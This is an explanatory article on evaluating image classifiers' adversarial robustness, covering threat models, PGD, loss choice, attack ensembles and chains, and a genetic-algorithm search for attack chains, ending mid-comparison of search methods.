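# Searching over sequences and combinations of adversarial attacks

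## Background: adversarial attacks, budgets and robust accuracy

An adversarial attack is a procedure that alters the input to a machine learning model so that the model gives a wrong answer. Researchers have published dozens of attacks on image classifiers, which are models that assign a label to an image, and no single attack works best against every classifier. To measure a classifier's robustness, an evaluator can therefore combine several attacks by running them separately on the same image, running them one after another, or optimising several kinds of change together. The number of possible combinations quickly reaches the thousands, and since 2020 several groups have used search algorithms to choose among them.

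### What the attacker may change

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, define an adversarial example as an input designed to make a machine learning system produce an erroneous output. An attacker who could make any change would always succeed, for example by painting a dog over a cat, so a threat model sets limits. It specifies the attacker's goal (any wrong label, or one particular wrong label), what the attacker knows, and which changes the attacker may make. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker can at most send images and see the resulting scores or labels. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker fully knows how the defence works, following the principle from cryptography that security should not depend on keeping a design secret.

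The limit on changes usually takes the form of a distance. Write $x$ for the original image, as a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, and $z$ for the altered one. The feasible set, meaning everything the attacker may produce from $x$, is

$$S(x)=\{\,z\in[0,1]^d : \|z-x\|_p\le\epsilon\,\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Two ways of measuring the distance dominate:

$$\|z-x\|_\infty=\max_i|z_i-x_i|,\qquad \|z-x\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (z_i-x_i)^2}.$$

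The $\ell_\infty$ limit caps the change to each number separately, and the $\ell_2$ limit caps the overall size of the change. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budgets are 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 for $\ell_2$.

An ordinary image file stores each pixel's red, green and blue values as integers from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets the attacker change all 3,072 values in the image at once, each by up to eight levels in either direction. A red value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128, and a red value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11, because values cannot go below zero. The $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 corresponds to 127.5 levels, which the attacker can apply to a single value or spread over all 3,072 at about 2.3 levels each. Changing every value by eight levels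 gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget, so accuracies under the two budgets are not comparable.

Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits don't describe real attackers well, but defend them as precise enough to make progress measurable. A semantic perturbation such as a small rotation needs a separate budget, because it can change many pixel values by far more than eight levels and still leave the picture recognisable.

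### Projected gradient descent

Inside the feasible set, the attacker looks for the point where the model does worst. In practice this means maximising a loss $L(z,y)$, a number that grows as the model moves away from the correct label $y$. The standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference attack of the field. Its update under an $\ell_\infty$ limit is

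$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{S(x)}\!\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_{x}L(x^{t},y)\right).$$

The attack starts at the original image or at a random point of the feasible set, and then repeats three operations:

1. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives for every number in the image the direction that raises the loss.
2. It moves every number by the same step size $\alpha$ in that direction. Only the sign of the gradient counts, because each number has its own allowance under the $\ell_\infty$ limit and there is nothing to gain from leaving any of it unused.
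3. It projects the result back into the feasible set ($\Pi$ in the formula), which here means clipping every number to within $\epsilon$ of its original value and to the range from 0 to 1.

With a budget of eight levels and a step of two, a red value of 120 rises to 122, 124, 126 and then 128 if the gradient's sign stays positive. A fifth step would bring it to 130, so the projection returns it to 128. Under an $\ell_2$ limit, each step instead follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole change if its length exceeds the limit.

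Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured, too optimistically, that no gradient-based attack would find much better points, and called PGD the "ultimate" first-order adversary. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and its usual loss. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of $2\epsilon$. At set points it checks whether the loss is still rising, and if not, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far. The user chooses only the number of steps.

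### The choice of loss

What the attacker wants is a wrong label, and that is a yes-or-no outcome with no useful gradient. The loss is a smooth substitute, and a bad substitute can make a weak model look strong. Let $s_1,\dots,s_K$ be the model's raw scores for the $K$ classes, $p_y$ the probability it assigns to the correct class, and $s_{(k)}$ the $k$-th largest score. The common choices are

$$\text{cross-entropy: } -\log p_y=-s_y+\log\textstyle\sum_j e^{s_j},\qquad \text{margin: } \max_{i\ne y}s_i-s_y,$$

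$$\text{difference of logits ratio (DLR): } -\frac{s_y-\max_{i\neq y}s_i}{s_{(1)}-s_{(3)}}.$$

Suppose a three-class model gives scores of 10, 6 and 2, and the first class is correct. The model assigns that class a probability of 0.98, the margin loss is −4 and the DLR loss is −0.5. Multiplying all scores by ten leaves the model's decisions unchanged on every image, but the probability of the correct class is then only about $4\times10^{-18}$ below 1, and the cross-entropy gradient shrinks in proportion. With even larger scores, the computer rounds the gradient to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The margin loss, now −40, keeps a usable gradient and is positive exactly when the model is wrong. The DLR loss, which Croce and Hein introduced, does not change under rescaling.

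An attack's loss function can greatly affect how far it lowers a model's accuracy. On one defended CIFAR-10 model with 93.52% accuracy on unaltered images, Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 89.48% with cross-entropy loss and to 0.00% with a targeted version of the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss.

A targeted loss replaces "any wrong class" with one chosen class $t$, for instance by replacing the largest wrong score with $s_t$ (the targeted DLR loss also adjusts the denominator). The attacker repeats the run for several targets, which usually finds more adversarial examples but takes longer. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, measured both effects on a CIFAR-10 model trained on attacked images (adversarial training). At 8/255, the model's accuracy under Auto-PGD was 70.28% with cross-entropy,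 68.23% with DLR and 67.29% with targeted DLR. The targeted attack took 1,938 seconds, about seven times as long as either of the others.

### Counting cost and success

Running time depends on the hardware, so most work on combined attacks counts gradient evaluations, the number of times the attack computes the model's gradient. PGD uses one per step, so 100 steps against each of nine target classes take 900 gradient evaluations per image. An attack that only queries the model for its scores computes no gradients, so its count is zero however many queries it makes.

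For success there are two measures, and they have different denominators. Robust accuracy is the share of *all* test images that the model classifies correctly and the attack fails to break, the definition that *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) still uses. Attack success rate is the share of the *initially correct* images that the attack breaks. Hence

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\text{clean accuracy}\times(1-\text{attack success rate}),$$

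where clean accuracy is the accuracy on unaltered images. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, give a small run that shows the conversion. Of 50 CIFAR-10 images, the model classifies 46 correctly, a clean accuracy of 92%. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy breaks 19 of the 46, and Auto-PGD with DLR then breaks one of the remaining 27. The success rate is 20/46, or 43.5%, and the robust accuracy is 26/50, or 52%. Someone who simply subtracted the success rate from 100% would get 56.5%. With 50 images, each image is also worth two percentage points; on the full test set the same model's robust accuracy is 59.53%.

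### Why a lower figure is a better measurement

A model's true robust accuracy is the share of test images for which *no* point of the feasible set yields a wrong label. An attack $a$ tries only some of those points. When it succeeds, it has proved that the image is vulnerable. When it fails, the image may be safe or the attack may have looked in the wrong place. So for a classifier $f$ and any attack whose output stays inside the feasible set,

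$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\min_{z\in S(x_i)}\mathbf 1[f(z)=y_i]\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbf 1[f(a(x_i))=y_i].$$

The left side is the true value and the right side is the measured one. The symbol $\mathbf 1$ is 1 when the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Every attack therefore gives an upper bound on the true value, and of two attacks on the same model, the one that leaves less accuracy is closer to it. In the runs by Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 70.28% was a looser bound than 67.29% on the same quantity.

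This only works if the threat model and the test images are the same. A larger budget lowers the true value, and a different sample of images changes both the true value and the measured one. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tested models on a quarter of the usual images, left out one of the standard attacks, and got figures about half a point above the published ones.

The gap between this upper bound and the true robust accuracy is usually unknown, because measuring it would require proving that no adversarial example exists for a given image, and such proofs are hard to obtain for large networks. For one CIFAR-10 model, RobustBench lists both a proven lower bound of 32.24% and an upper bound from attacks of 32.64%, so the true value lies within a 0.4-point range. The tradeoff is a clean accuracy of only 44.73%.

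### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published with Auto-PGD, is a fixed ensemble of four attacks: Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with targeted DLR, FAB (which looks for the smallest change that flips the label) and Square Attack (a random search that needs only the model's scores). An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies AutoAttack to defended classifiers and also accepts lower robust accuracy figures from attacks others have adapted to a particular defence.

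In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 models on its four norm-bounded tracks. Of these, 98 were on the CIFAR-10 track at 8/255, where the mean robust accuracy was 53.44%. In April 2026 the best of the 98 had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, and the newest entries dated from 2024. An ordinary undefended model had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy.

The second place illustrates the upper-bound argument. *MeanSparse* (2024) added an operator to the leading model and reported a record 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to the operator later reduced this to 73.10%, below the figure for the model without the operator. Bunzel still names MeanSparse as the most robust model because *VanillaBench* uses the AutoAttack figures rather than the best-known ones.

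### From hand-picked attacks to search

Such revisions have a long history. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker, which stopped the usual attacks without removing the adversarial examples. Defenders responded by testing their defences with attacks tailored to them, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) still circumvented thirteen defences that had been tested this way. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. Most of the original papers had used PGD or a weaker attack, with settings chosen by hand.

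AutoAttack removed the tuning, but people had still picked its four components. *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) argued that manual selection tends to be sub-optimal and can give a mistaken picture of a model's security. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) made the same criticism of ensembles built by hand, and added that experts need a lot of time to build them. Tramèr and colleagues had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from their thirteen cases, namely that adaptive attacks "cannot" be automated and always need tuning to the defence. On that view, a search can pick and order the attacks in its pool but will not invent the one a new defence requires, and the MeanSparse case suggests the same.

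Both groups took inspiration from automated machine learning, where algorithms already chose network architectures, training settings and data augmentation. Combinations of attacks are easier to score than architectures, because a candidate architecture normally has to be trained first, while a combination of attacks only has to be run against a trained model. For CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues did this with 4,000 images.

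## Ways to combine attacks: ensemble, chain and joint optimisation

An attack ensemble runs several attacks separately on the same image, while an attack chain runs them one after another. Joint optimisation tunes the settings of several kinds of change together, such as a rotation angle and a noise pattern.

Papers use these names inconsistently. *OASIS* (2026), which concerns attacks on text, uses "attack chain" for an ensemble, a list of attacks tried one by one on the original text until one succeeds. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) uses "Ensemble-PGD" for joint optimisation.

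### Ensembles

Let $q(z)$ be 1 if the model misclassifies the image $z$ and 0 otherwise, and let $A_i(x)$ be the output of attack $i$ on the image $x$. An ensemble of $N$ attacks has the result

$$Q_{\text{ens}}(x)=\max_{i=1,\dots,N} q(A_i(x)).$$

The maximum of a set is never smaller than any of its members, so the ensemble breaks every image that at least one component breaks, and its success rate is at least that of its best component. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that adding an attack to an ensemble never lowers its success rate. They fix the random seeds of all attacks, because a randomised attack could otherwise miss an image on its second run that it broke on its first. The guarantee also assumes that each component runs for the same number of steps alone as in the ensemble. The best component might still have a higher success rate than the ensemble if it were given all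 the steps.

The maximum over attacks has to be taken for each image before averaging over images. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018), which calls this "attack bundling", shows how much reporting only the strongest single attack can overstate robustness. If ten attacks each break a different one of ten images, each attack alone leaves 90% robust accuracy, but together they leave 0%. Carlini and colleagues also recommend counting per image, but note that in practice the strongest single attack often comes close to the per-image figure.

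A newer variant replaces the yes-or-no outcome with a distance. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) combines minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that flips the label. If attack $i$ needs a change of size $d_i(x)$, the ensemble's result is $d(x)=\min_i d_i(x)$, and the image counts as robust at budget $\epsilon$ exactly when $d(x)>\epsilon$. One set of runs thus gives a robust accuracy for every budget. More computation can only lower $d(x)$, which tightens the estimate.

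### Chains

In a chain, each attack takes the previous output as its starting point:

$$z_0=x,\qquad z_i=A_i(z_{i-1}),\qquad z_N=A_N(\dots A_2(A_1(x))).$$

The changes made by chained attacks can add up. Three attacks that are each allowed to change a pixel value by eight levels could together change it by 24, so Mao and colleagues re-project the image between attacks to keep the total change within the overall budget.

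If only the final image $z_N$ counts, a chain can do worse than any of its components. A later attack may turn a misclassified image back into a correctly classified one, for example when a rotation blurs noise that an earlier attack had fitted to individual pixels. It may also fail when it starts from $z_1$, even though it would have succeeded from $x$. Hsiung and colleagues normally stop the chain as soon as an image is misclassified, and report that the success rate falls by about 2% without this rule. They attribute the drop to the irregular shape of the loss function.

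The remedy is to check every intermediate output and count the image as broken if any of them succeeds:

$$Q_{\text{chain}}(x)=\max_{i=1,\dots,N} q(z_i).$$

Mao and colleagues do this. Since $z_1$ is what the first attack produces alone, the chain now breaks at least as many images as its first component does with the same seed and number of steps. This isn't guaranteed for the second or later components, which would have started from $x$ if run alone. Saving the outputs requires no extra gradient evaluations.

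Mao and colleagues also include an identity step, an "attack" that returns its input unchanged, so that a chain of fixed length can represent a shorter chain or a single attack. In one experiment, their search for a chain of length three selected a one-step gradient attack, the identity and a 100-step attack with momentum, so the result was effectively a chain of two attacks.

If a search evaluates each attack on its own as well as the combinations, and ranks them all only by success rate, the winner succeeds on at least as many of the images used in the search as the best single attack. A search that samples only part of the space may not evaluate every attack on its own. Mao and colleagues' score also penalises gradient evaluations, so a weaker chain that uses fewer of them can rank higher.

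Even when both conditions hold, the result is not guaranteed to carry over to new images. The best of many candidates leads partly by luck with the images used to compare them. Mao and colleagues therefore searched on training images and reported results on the 10,000 test images.

They also argue that chains are the more general form, since chains can represent single attacks and, as a "policy ensemble", ensembles too. The claim about ensembles is true only in a weak sense, because it takes several chains, run separately, to reproduce an ensemble. One chain cannot do so because only its first real attack starts from the original image.

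### An example with ten images

Suppose a model classifies ten images correctly, and an evaluator has two attacks, A and B. The table shows invented results, with a cross wherever an attack makes the model misclassify an image.

| Image | A alone | B alone | Ensemble | A then B, final output | A then B, all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × | | × | × | × |
| 2 | × | | × | × | × |
| 3 | × | | × | | × |
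| 4 | × | × | × | × | × |
| 5 | × | × | × | × | × |
| 6 | | × | × | × | × |
| 7 | | × | × | | |
| 8 | | | | × | × |
| 9 | | | | | |
| 10 | | | | | |
| Robust accuracy | 50% | 60% | 30% | 40% | 30% |

A breaks five images and B breaks four, with only images 4 and 5 in common, so the ensemble breaks seven. The chain breaks image 8, which neither attack breaks alone, because A moves it close to a wrong class and B then moves it into that class. The chain fails on image 3 because B undoes A's success. It also fails on image 7, which B would have broken from the original, because A moves the image to a worse starting point for B.

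Keeping all outputs recovers image 3 but not image 7. The chain then ties with the ensemble at 30%, but the two break different sets of images. Each uses one run of A and one of B. With a second run of B, an evaluator can combine them by running A and B each from the original, then B from A's output. Together these runs break eight images and leave 20%.

In this example, the final-output chain happens to break more images than either A or B alone. If B had also undone A's success on images 1 and 2, the chain would have ended with four broken images, fewer than A alone.

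### Joint optimisation

The third form applies to transformations with parameters. Let $T_k(\cdot\,;\delta_k)$ be the $k$-th transformation, say a rotation by $\delta_k$ degrees, and $E_k$ the allowed range of its parameter. For a fixed order, joint optimisation looks for

$$\max_{\delta_1\in E_1,\dots,\delta_N\in E_N} L\big(T_N(\cdots T_1(x;\delta_1)\cdots;\delta_N),\,y\big).$$

Joint optimisation computes one gradient with respect to all the parameters at each step and updates them together. The alternative, which Hsiung and colleagues call component-wise PGD, tunes the first parameter for several steps, applies the result, and moves on to the second.

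In theory, joint optimisation does at least as well as tuning one parameter after another, because the joint maximum of $L$ is taken over every point that sequential tuning can reach. If every parameter's range includes "no change" and the sign of $L$ shows whether the model is wrong, as with the margin loss, the joint maximum fools the model on every image that any component attack can. But gradient steps don't necessarily find this maximum.

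Hsiung and colleagues compared joint optimisation with optimising one component at a time on twelve CIFAR-10 models and seven combinations of transformations and orderings. Joint optimisation had the lower success rate in 83 of the 84 cases. Against a model trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the combination of four colour changes and rotation succeeded 46.3% of the time when optimised jointly and 75.5% when optimised one component at a time. With $\ell_\infty$ noise added, the rates were 72.0% and 95.8%. They suspect that the joint problem is harder because it has more variables. The difference in computation may also play a part, since optimising six components for ten steps each takes 60 gradient evaluations per pass, while ten joint steps take ten.

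On an ordinary undefended model, 20 steps of PGD using only bounded noise broke all the initially correct images, while the joint attack broke only 91.5%. The joint attack could have used the same noise and left colour and rotation unchanged, so its feasible set included successful attacks on the remaining 8.5%, but the optimiser didn't find them.

### Why a chain might help

Mao and colleagues argue mainly that the first attack gives the next one a better starting point. The first attack moves the image towards the decision boundary, the border between images the model labels correctly and those it mislabels, so the next attack has less distance to cover. They cite earlier work in which attacks worked better from some starting points near the boundary than from the original images.

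The next attack determines how much of the starting point is preserved. Mao and colleagues converted their gradient attacks to the adaptive step size of Auto-PGD. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, its first step of $2\epsilon$ moves every pixel value to one end of its allowed range, depending only on the sign of the gradient. The inherited image therefore determines the direction of the first step, but its position is then lost. Auto-PGD can still return to that position when it halves the step size, because Croce and Hein count the starting point among the candidates for the best point so far. The first opportunity comes after 22% of the steps. An attack that begins with a random jump also loses some of the inherited position.

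A second possible reason is that the loss changes between attacks. Take a three-class model and two altered versions of an image, with scores of (5, 4, 4) and (5, 4.6, 0), where the first class is correct. Cross-entropy is 0.55 for the first version and 0.52 for the second, so an attack that maximises it ranks the first higher. The margin loss is −1 for the first and −0.4 for the second, because the second is closer to a wrong label. An attack with the margin loss can start from the cross-entropy attack's result and raise one wrong class's score above the other's. An ensemble can mix losses too, so the chain adds only that the attack with the second loss starts from the first one's result.

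Mao and colleagues' evidence for this is mixed. They found that chaining two attacks built on the same principle, PGD and PGD with momentum, helped little. They also say that in their best $\ell_\infty$ chain, a margin-loss attack assists attacks that use cross-entropy. But the two attacks before the margin-loss attack are both MultiTargeted, which, according to their appendix, maximises the margin towards one wrong class after another, so the loss function hardly changes along the chain.

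The third reason, escape from a local optimum, could explain why the same attack appears twice in a row. By the end of a run, Auto-PGD's steps are so small that it can only refine its current point. A second run restarts with large steps and may reach a different region. However, Mądry and colleagues found that random restarts ended at very similar losses. Where that holds, reaching a different region would improve the attack little.

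### The choices an evaluator faces

For attacks that share one threat model, an ensemble is the safer default because of its guarantee, and a chain is worth adding if there is computation to spare. The comparison is harder to interpret when the attacks make different kinds of change. Mao and colleagues chained a spatial attack (rotation and shifting) with a one-step gradient attack, and the chain produced a 26% higher error rate than an ensemble of the two. However, the chain's images are both rotated and noisy, and neither attack alone is allowed to produce such images.

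The attacks in the pool limit what any combination of them can achieve. Scionis and colleagues use only attacks that need gradients, and they acknowledge that their method does not faithfully evaluate defences that obscure gradients. More computation cannot fix this. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which does not use gradients, for such defences.

Mao and colleagues tried chains of one, two, three, five and seven attacks, and the longer chains reduced accuracy more. But the single attack had 100 steps and the chain of three had 200, so some of the gain may come from the extra steps. In the chain of five, the last two attacks had budgets of only 2/255 and 1/255 and 26 steps in total, which suggests that the extra attacks added little. The user has to set the length of a chain in advance, while Liu and colleagues' procedure sets the size of the ensemble automatically.

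In an ensemble with fixed seeds, the order of the attacks affects only the amount of computation, and starting with the attack that breaks the most images per step reduces it. The order of attacks in a chain affects how many images they break. On ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, Hsiung and colleagues broke 60.6% of one model's initially correct images with rotation followed by bounded noise, and 52.5% with the reverse order. A likely reason is that noise added last is fitted to the image the model receives.

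Each component also needs a budget. In an ensemble, every attack can use the full perturbation budget because their perturbations are never added together, so the attacks only have to share the steps. Dividing the steps equally wastes some. In one of Scionis and colleagues' ensembles, two attacks received 1,000 queries each for their basic run and another received 100, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the model. In a chain, the evaluator has to decide how many steps and how much of the perturbation budget each attack may use.

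Stopping at the first successful attack saves computation and, in a chain, keeps later attacks from undoing the success. It also makes the number of queries depend on the model. Scionis and colleagues measured 192 queries per image for AutoAttack on a model with 0% robust accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ noise, and 6,691 on one with 67.8%. An evaluator who wants the smallest successful change must continue after the first success, since a later attack may find a smaller one.

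## Searching for an attack chain with a genetic algorithm

Building a chain of three attacks takes nine decisions, because each position needs an attack, a perturbation budget and a number of steps. Mao and colleagues use a genetic algorithm to make all nine. It maintains a set of candidate chains, recombines and alters them, and keeps the better ones each round.

### The pool and the encoding

Their pool holds 32 operations: six attacks under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, six under an $\ell_2$ limit, 19 for a threat model without a norm limit, and the identity step. The search never mixes the three groups. Each group forms its own search space together with the identity step, so a search for an $\ell_\infty$ chain chooses among seven operations:

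| Operation | What it does | Gradient evaluations for $t$ steps |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (fast gradient sign method) | takes a single step of the full budget | 1 |
| PGD | follows the cross-entropy gradient from a random start | $t$ |
| Momentum attack | follows a running average of past gradients | $t$ |
| Margin-loss attack | runs PGD with the margin loss | $t$ |
| MultiTargeted | runs PGD once for each of nine wrong classes | $9t$ |
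| SPSA | estimates the gradient from pairs of queries | 0 |
| Identity | returns the image unchanged | 0 |

The $\ell_2$ space has its own versions of PGD and the momentum, margin-loss and MultiTargeted attacks. It adds Square Attack and DDN, a minimum-norm attack that shrinks the perturbation while the model misclassifies the image and raises the loss while the model classifies it correctly. The unrestricted space consists of SPSA, 17 image corruptions such as fog and blur, and a spatial attack that tries 125 combinations of rotation and shift.

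A policy lists an operation, a budget and a number of steps for each position. Budgets and steps each have eight evenly spaced levels. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10, the budgets run from 1/255 to 8/255 and the steps from 25 to 200, or up to 1,000 for SPSA. Step sizes do not appear in the encoding, because the attacks use Auto-PGD's adaptive rule. Each position therefore has $8\times8\times7=448$ settings, and a chain of three has

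$$(8\times 8\times 7)^3=448^3=89{,}915{,}392$$

possible encodings, about 90 million. Many of them describe the same chain, since the identity step ignores its budget and steps and FGSM always takes one step. Without these duplicates there are 328 settings of a real attack and about 35 million different chains of up to three attacks. Mao and colleagues write of "thousands" of possible policies, which fits only the unrestricted space. There the budgets and steps stay fixed, and 20 operations in three positions give 8,000 policies.

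### Re-projection between attacks

Chains need re-projection because, in Mao and colleagues' formulas, each attack's budget counts from the image it receives. For an attack's output $z$ and an overall budget $\epsilon$, the two versions are

$$\ell_\infty:\; z\leftarrow x+\operatorname{clip}(z-x,-\epsilon,\epsilon),\qquad \ell_2:\; z\leftarrow x+\min\!\left(1,\frac{\epsilon}{\|z-x\|_2}\right)(z-x).$$

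If a red value is 120 and the overall budget is eight levels, the first attack can raise the value to 128. A second attack with a budget of three levels can then move it anywhere from 125 to 131, and re-projection reduces anything above 128 to 128. A small budget late in the chain thus keeps the image close to what the earlier attacks produced. With the full eight levels, the second attack could reach any value from 120 to 128, but not 112 to 119, which the overall budget also allows.

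Re-projection can undo a successful attack because the reduced change may no longer fool the model, so the evaluator has to test the image after re-projection. Mao and colleagues describe re-projecting between consecutive attacks, but the last attack's output needs it too, because it could otherwise fall outside the feasible set.

### How NSGA-II works

The algorithm Mao and colleagues chose is the non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm II (NSGA-II), which Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002), in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, designed for problems with several conflicting objectives. For attack chains, the two objectives are low robust accuracy and low cost. The algorithm starts with a population of random policies, and each generation then goes through five operations:

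1. Tournament selection draws two policies at random and makes the better one a parent.
2. Crossover cuts two parents at the same position and swaps the parts behind the cut.
3. Mutation changes single entries of the new policies at random, for instance a number of steps.
4. Evaluation runs the new policies on the search images.
5. Survival selection merges old and new policies and keeps the best, so that the population stays the same size.

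Because each policy has two scores, the algorithm ranks policies by dominance, as *Mathematical Runtime Analysis for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)* (Zheng and Doerr, 2021) describes. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and strictly better on one. Non-dominated sorting gives rank 1 to every policy that no other policy in the population dominates, sets these aside, then gives rank 2 to every policy that no other remaining policy dominates, and so on. The Pareto front is the set of best available trade-offs, meaning the score pairs of all policies that nothing in the whole search space dominates. The rank-1 policies are the algorithm's current approximation to this front.

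Within a rank, NSGA-II prefers policies that have few close neighbours. It sorts them by each score and adds up the gaps between the neighbours on either side:

$$\text{crowding distance}(s)=\sum_{k=1}^{2}\frac{f_k(\text{next})-f_k(\text{previous})}{f_k^{\max}-f_k^{\min}}.$$

Here $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the two scores, and the denominator is the range of the score within the rank. The policies at either end of the sorted list get an infinite distance, so the strongest policy and the one that needs the least computation stay in the population.

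### One generation with four policies

Suppose the population consists of four invented policies, P1 to P4, which all use the full perturbation budget. P2 wins a tournament against P3 because it dominates P3, and P4 wins another against P3 because it has a better rank. Crossover cuts these two parents after the first position. The child P5 combines the start of P4 with the end of P2, and the child P6 combines the start of P2 with the end of P4. Mutation then raises the number of steps in P6's last attack from 100 to 150. The table gives the number of steps in each attack and the scores of all six policies.

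| Policy | Attacks and steps | Gradient evaluations | Robust accuracy | Rank | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | PGD 50, identity, identity | 50 | 54% | 1 | infinite |
| P2 | margin-loss 100, PGD 50, identity | 150 | 52% | 1 | 1.15 |
| P3 | PGD 100, PGD 100, identity | 200 | 53% | 2 | not needed |
| P4 | MultiTargeted 50, identity, margin-loss 100 | 550 | 50% | 1 | infinite |
| P5 | MultiTargeted 50, PGD 50, identity | 500 | 50.5% | 1 | 0.85 |
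| P6 | margin-loss 100, identity, margin-loss 150 | 250 | 51% | 1 | 1.075 |

Four of the six survive. P3 is eliminated first because P2 is stronger and uses fewer gradient evaluations. The other five share rank 1, so crowding distance decides among them. P2's neighbours are P1 and P6, whose accuracies differ by 3 points out of a range of 4 and whose gradient evaluations differ by 200 out of a range of 500, so P2's distance is 0.75 + 0.4 = 1.15. P5 has the smallest distance because it is close to P4 in both scores, so it is eliminated too, and the next generation starts with P1, P2, P4 and P6.

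A small population can lose parts of the Pareto front in this way. Zheng and Doerr proved that, on a simple test problem, a version of NSGA-II without crossover misses a constant fraction of the front for an exponentially long time if the population is only as large as the front. In their experiments, about 20% of the front was missing on this problem and about 40% on another, but both end points remained. An evaluator who wants only the lowest robust accuracy needs just one of those end points.

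### One objective or two

Mao and colleagues call their search multi-objective, yet the objective they write down is a single number for the algorithm to minimise:

$$\mathcal L(s)=-\sum_x \mathbf 1[f(s(x))\ne y]+\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{N} t_i.$$

It multiplies the total number of steps by $\alpha$ and subtracts the number of misclassified images. With only one score, non-dominated sorting ranks the policies from best to worst, and crowding distance matters only for ties, so NSGA-II becomes an ordinary genetic algorithm.

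A weighted sum also commits the evaluator to one trade-off in advance. Srinivas and Deb (1994) warned that the solution then depends largely on the weights. Suppose the score in the invented example is the robust accuracy in points plus a penalty for each gradient evaluation, and the lowest score wins. P4 wins at a penalty of 0.001 points, P6 at 0.005 and P1 at 0.03. P5 never wins, because it beats P4 only at penalties above 0.01 and P6 only at penalties below 0.002.

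For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, Mao and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.001. Three gradient attacks take at most 600 steps in total, so the step penalty is at most 0.6, less than the effect of one misclassified image. Read literally, the objective therefore uses the number of steps only to choose between chains that fool the model on equally many images, unless a chain includes SPSA, which runs longer. If the first term were instead a share of the images, 100 extra steps would have to lower accuracy by ten points to offset their penalty. The chain they found takes 100 more steps than their best single attack and lowers accuracy by less than one additional point, which fits the literal reading.

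They also plot the policies they tried by accuracy and cost and draw a Pareto front, as one would after a search with two objectives. The search code would show which version they ran, but *A Multi-objective Memetic Algorithm for Auto Adversarial Attack Optimization Design* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2022) reports that they did not provide it.

### The chain the search found

Mao and colleagues ran the $\ell_\infty$ search on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. The winning policy uses the full budget of 8/255 in every position:

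1. MultiTargeted with 50 steps
2. MultiTargeted with 25 steps
3. The margin-loss attack with 125 steps

The search left out FGSM, PGD, the momentum attack, SPSA and the identity step. With SPSA gone, every attack in the chain depends on the model's gradients. MultiTargeted repeats its run for nine classes, so the cost per image is

$$9\times(50+25)+125=675+125=800\ \text{gradient evaluations}.$$

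The objective function counts this chain as only 200 steps because it treats a MultiTargeted step like any other. It therefore did little to steer the search away from MultiTargeted, its most computationally intensive attack. The best single attack, MultiTargeted with 100 steps, takes 900 gradient evaluations, more than the whole chain, although the objective counts it as half as many steps.

For $\ell_2$ attacks, the search selected MultiTargeted with 100 steps, PGD with 125 and DDN with 1,000, which takes 2,025 gradient evaluations by the same count. When Mao and colleagues repeated the $\ell_\infty$ search on other network architectures and datasets, MultiTargeted was always the first attack in the chain, and it was also the second except on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The search results therefore largely follow a simple pattern of running MultiTargeted at or near the full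 budget, then finishing with another attack.

### Did NSGA-II beat the other search methods fairly?

Mao and colleagues compared four ways of searching for the $\ell_\infty$ chain. Random search drew 100 policies and kept the best. In reinforcement learning, a small recurrent network proposed policies and learned from their scores. Bayesian optimisation fitted a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) to the scores so far and used it to pick the next policy. A GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day.

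| Search method | Robust accuracy under the policy found | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, 100 policies | 52.09% | 8 hours |
| Reinforcement learning | 51.44% | 5 GPU-days |
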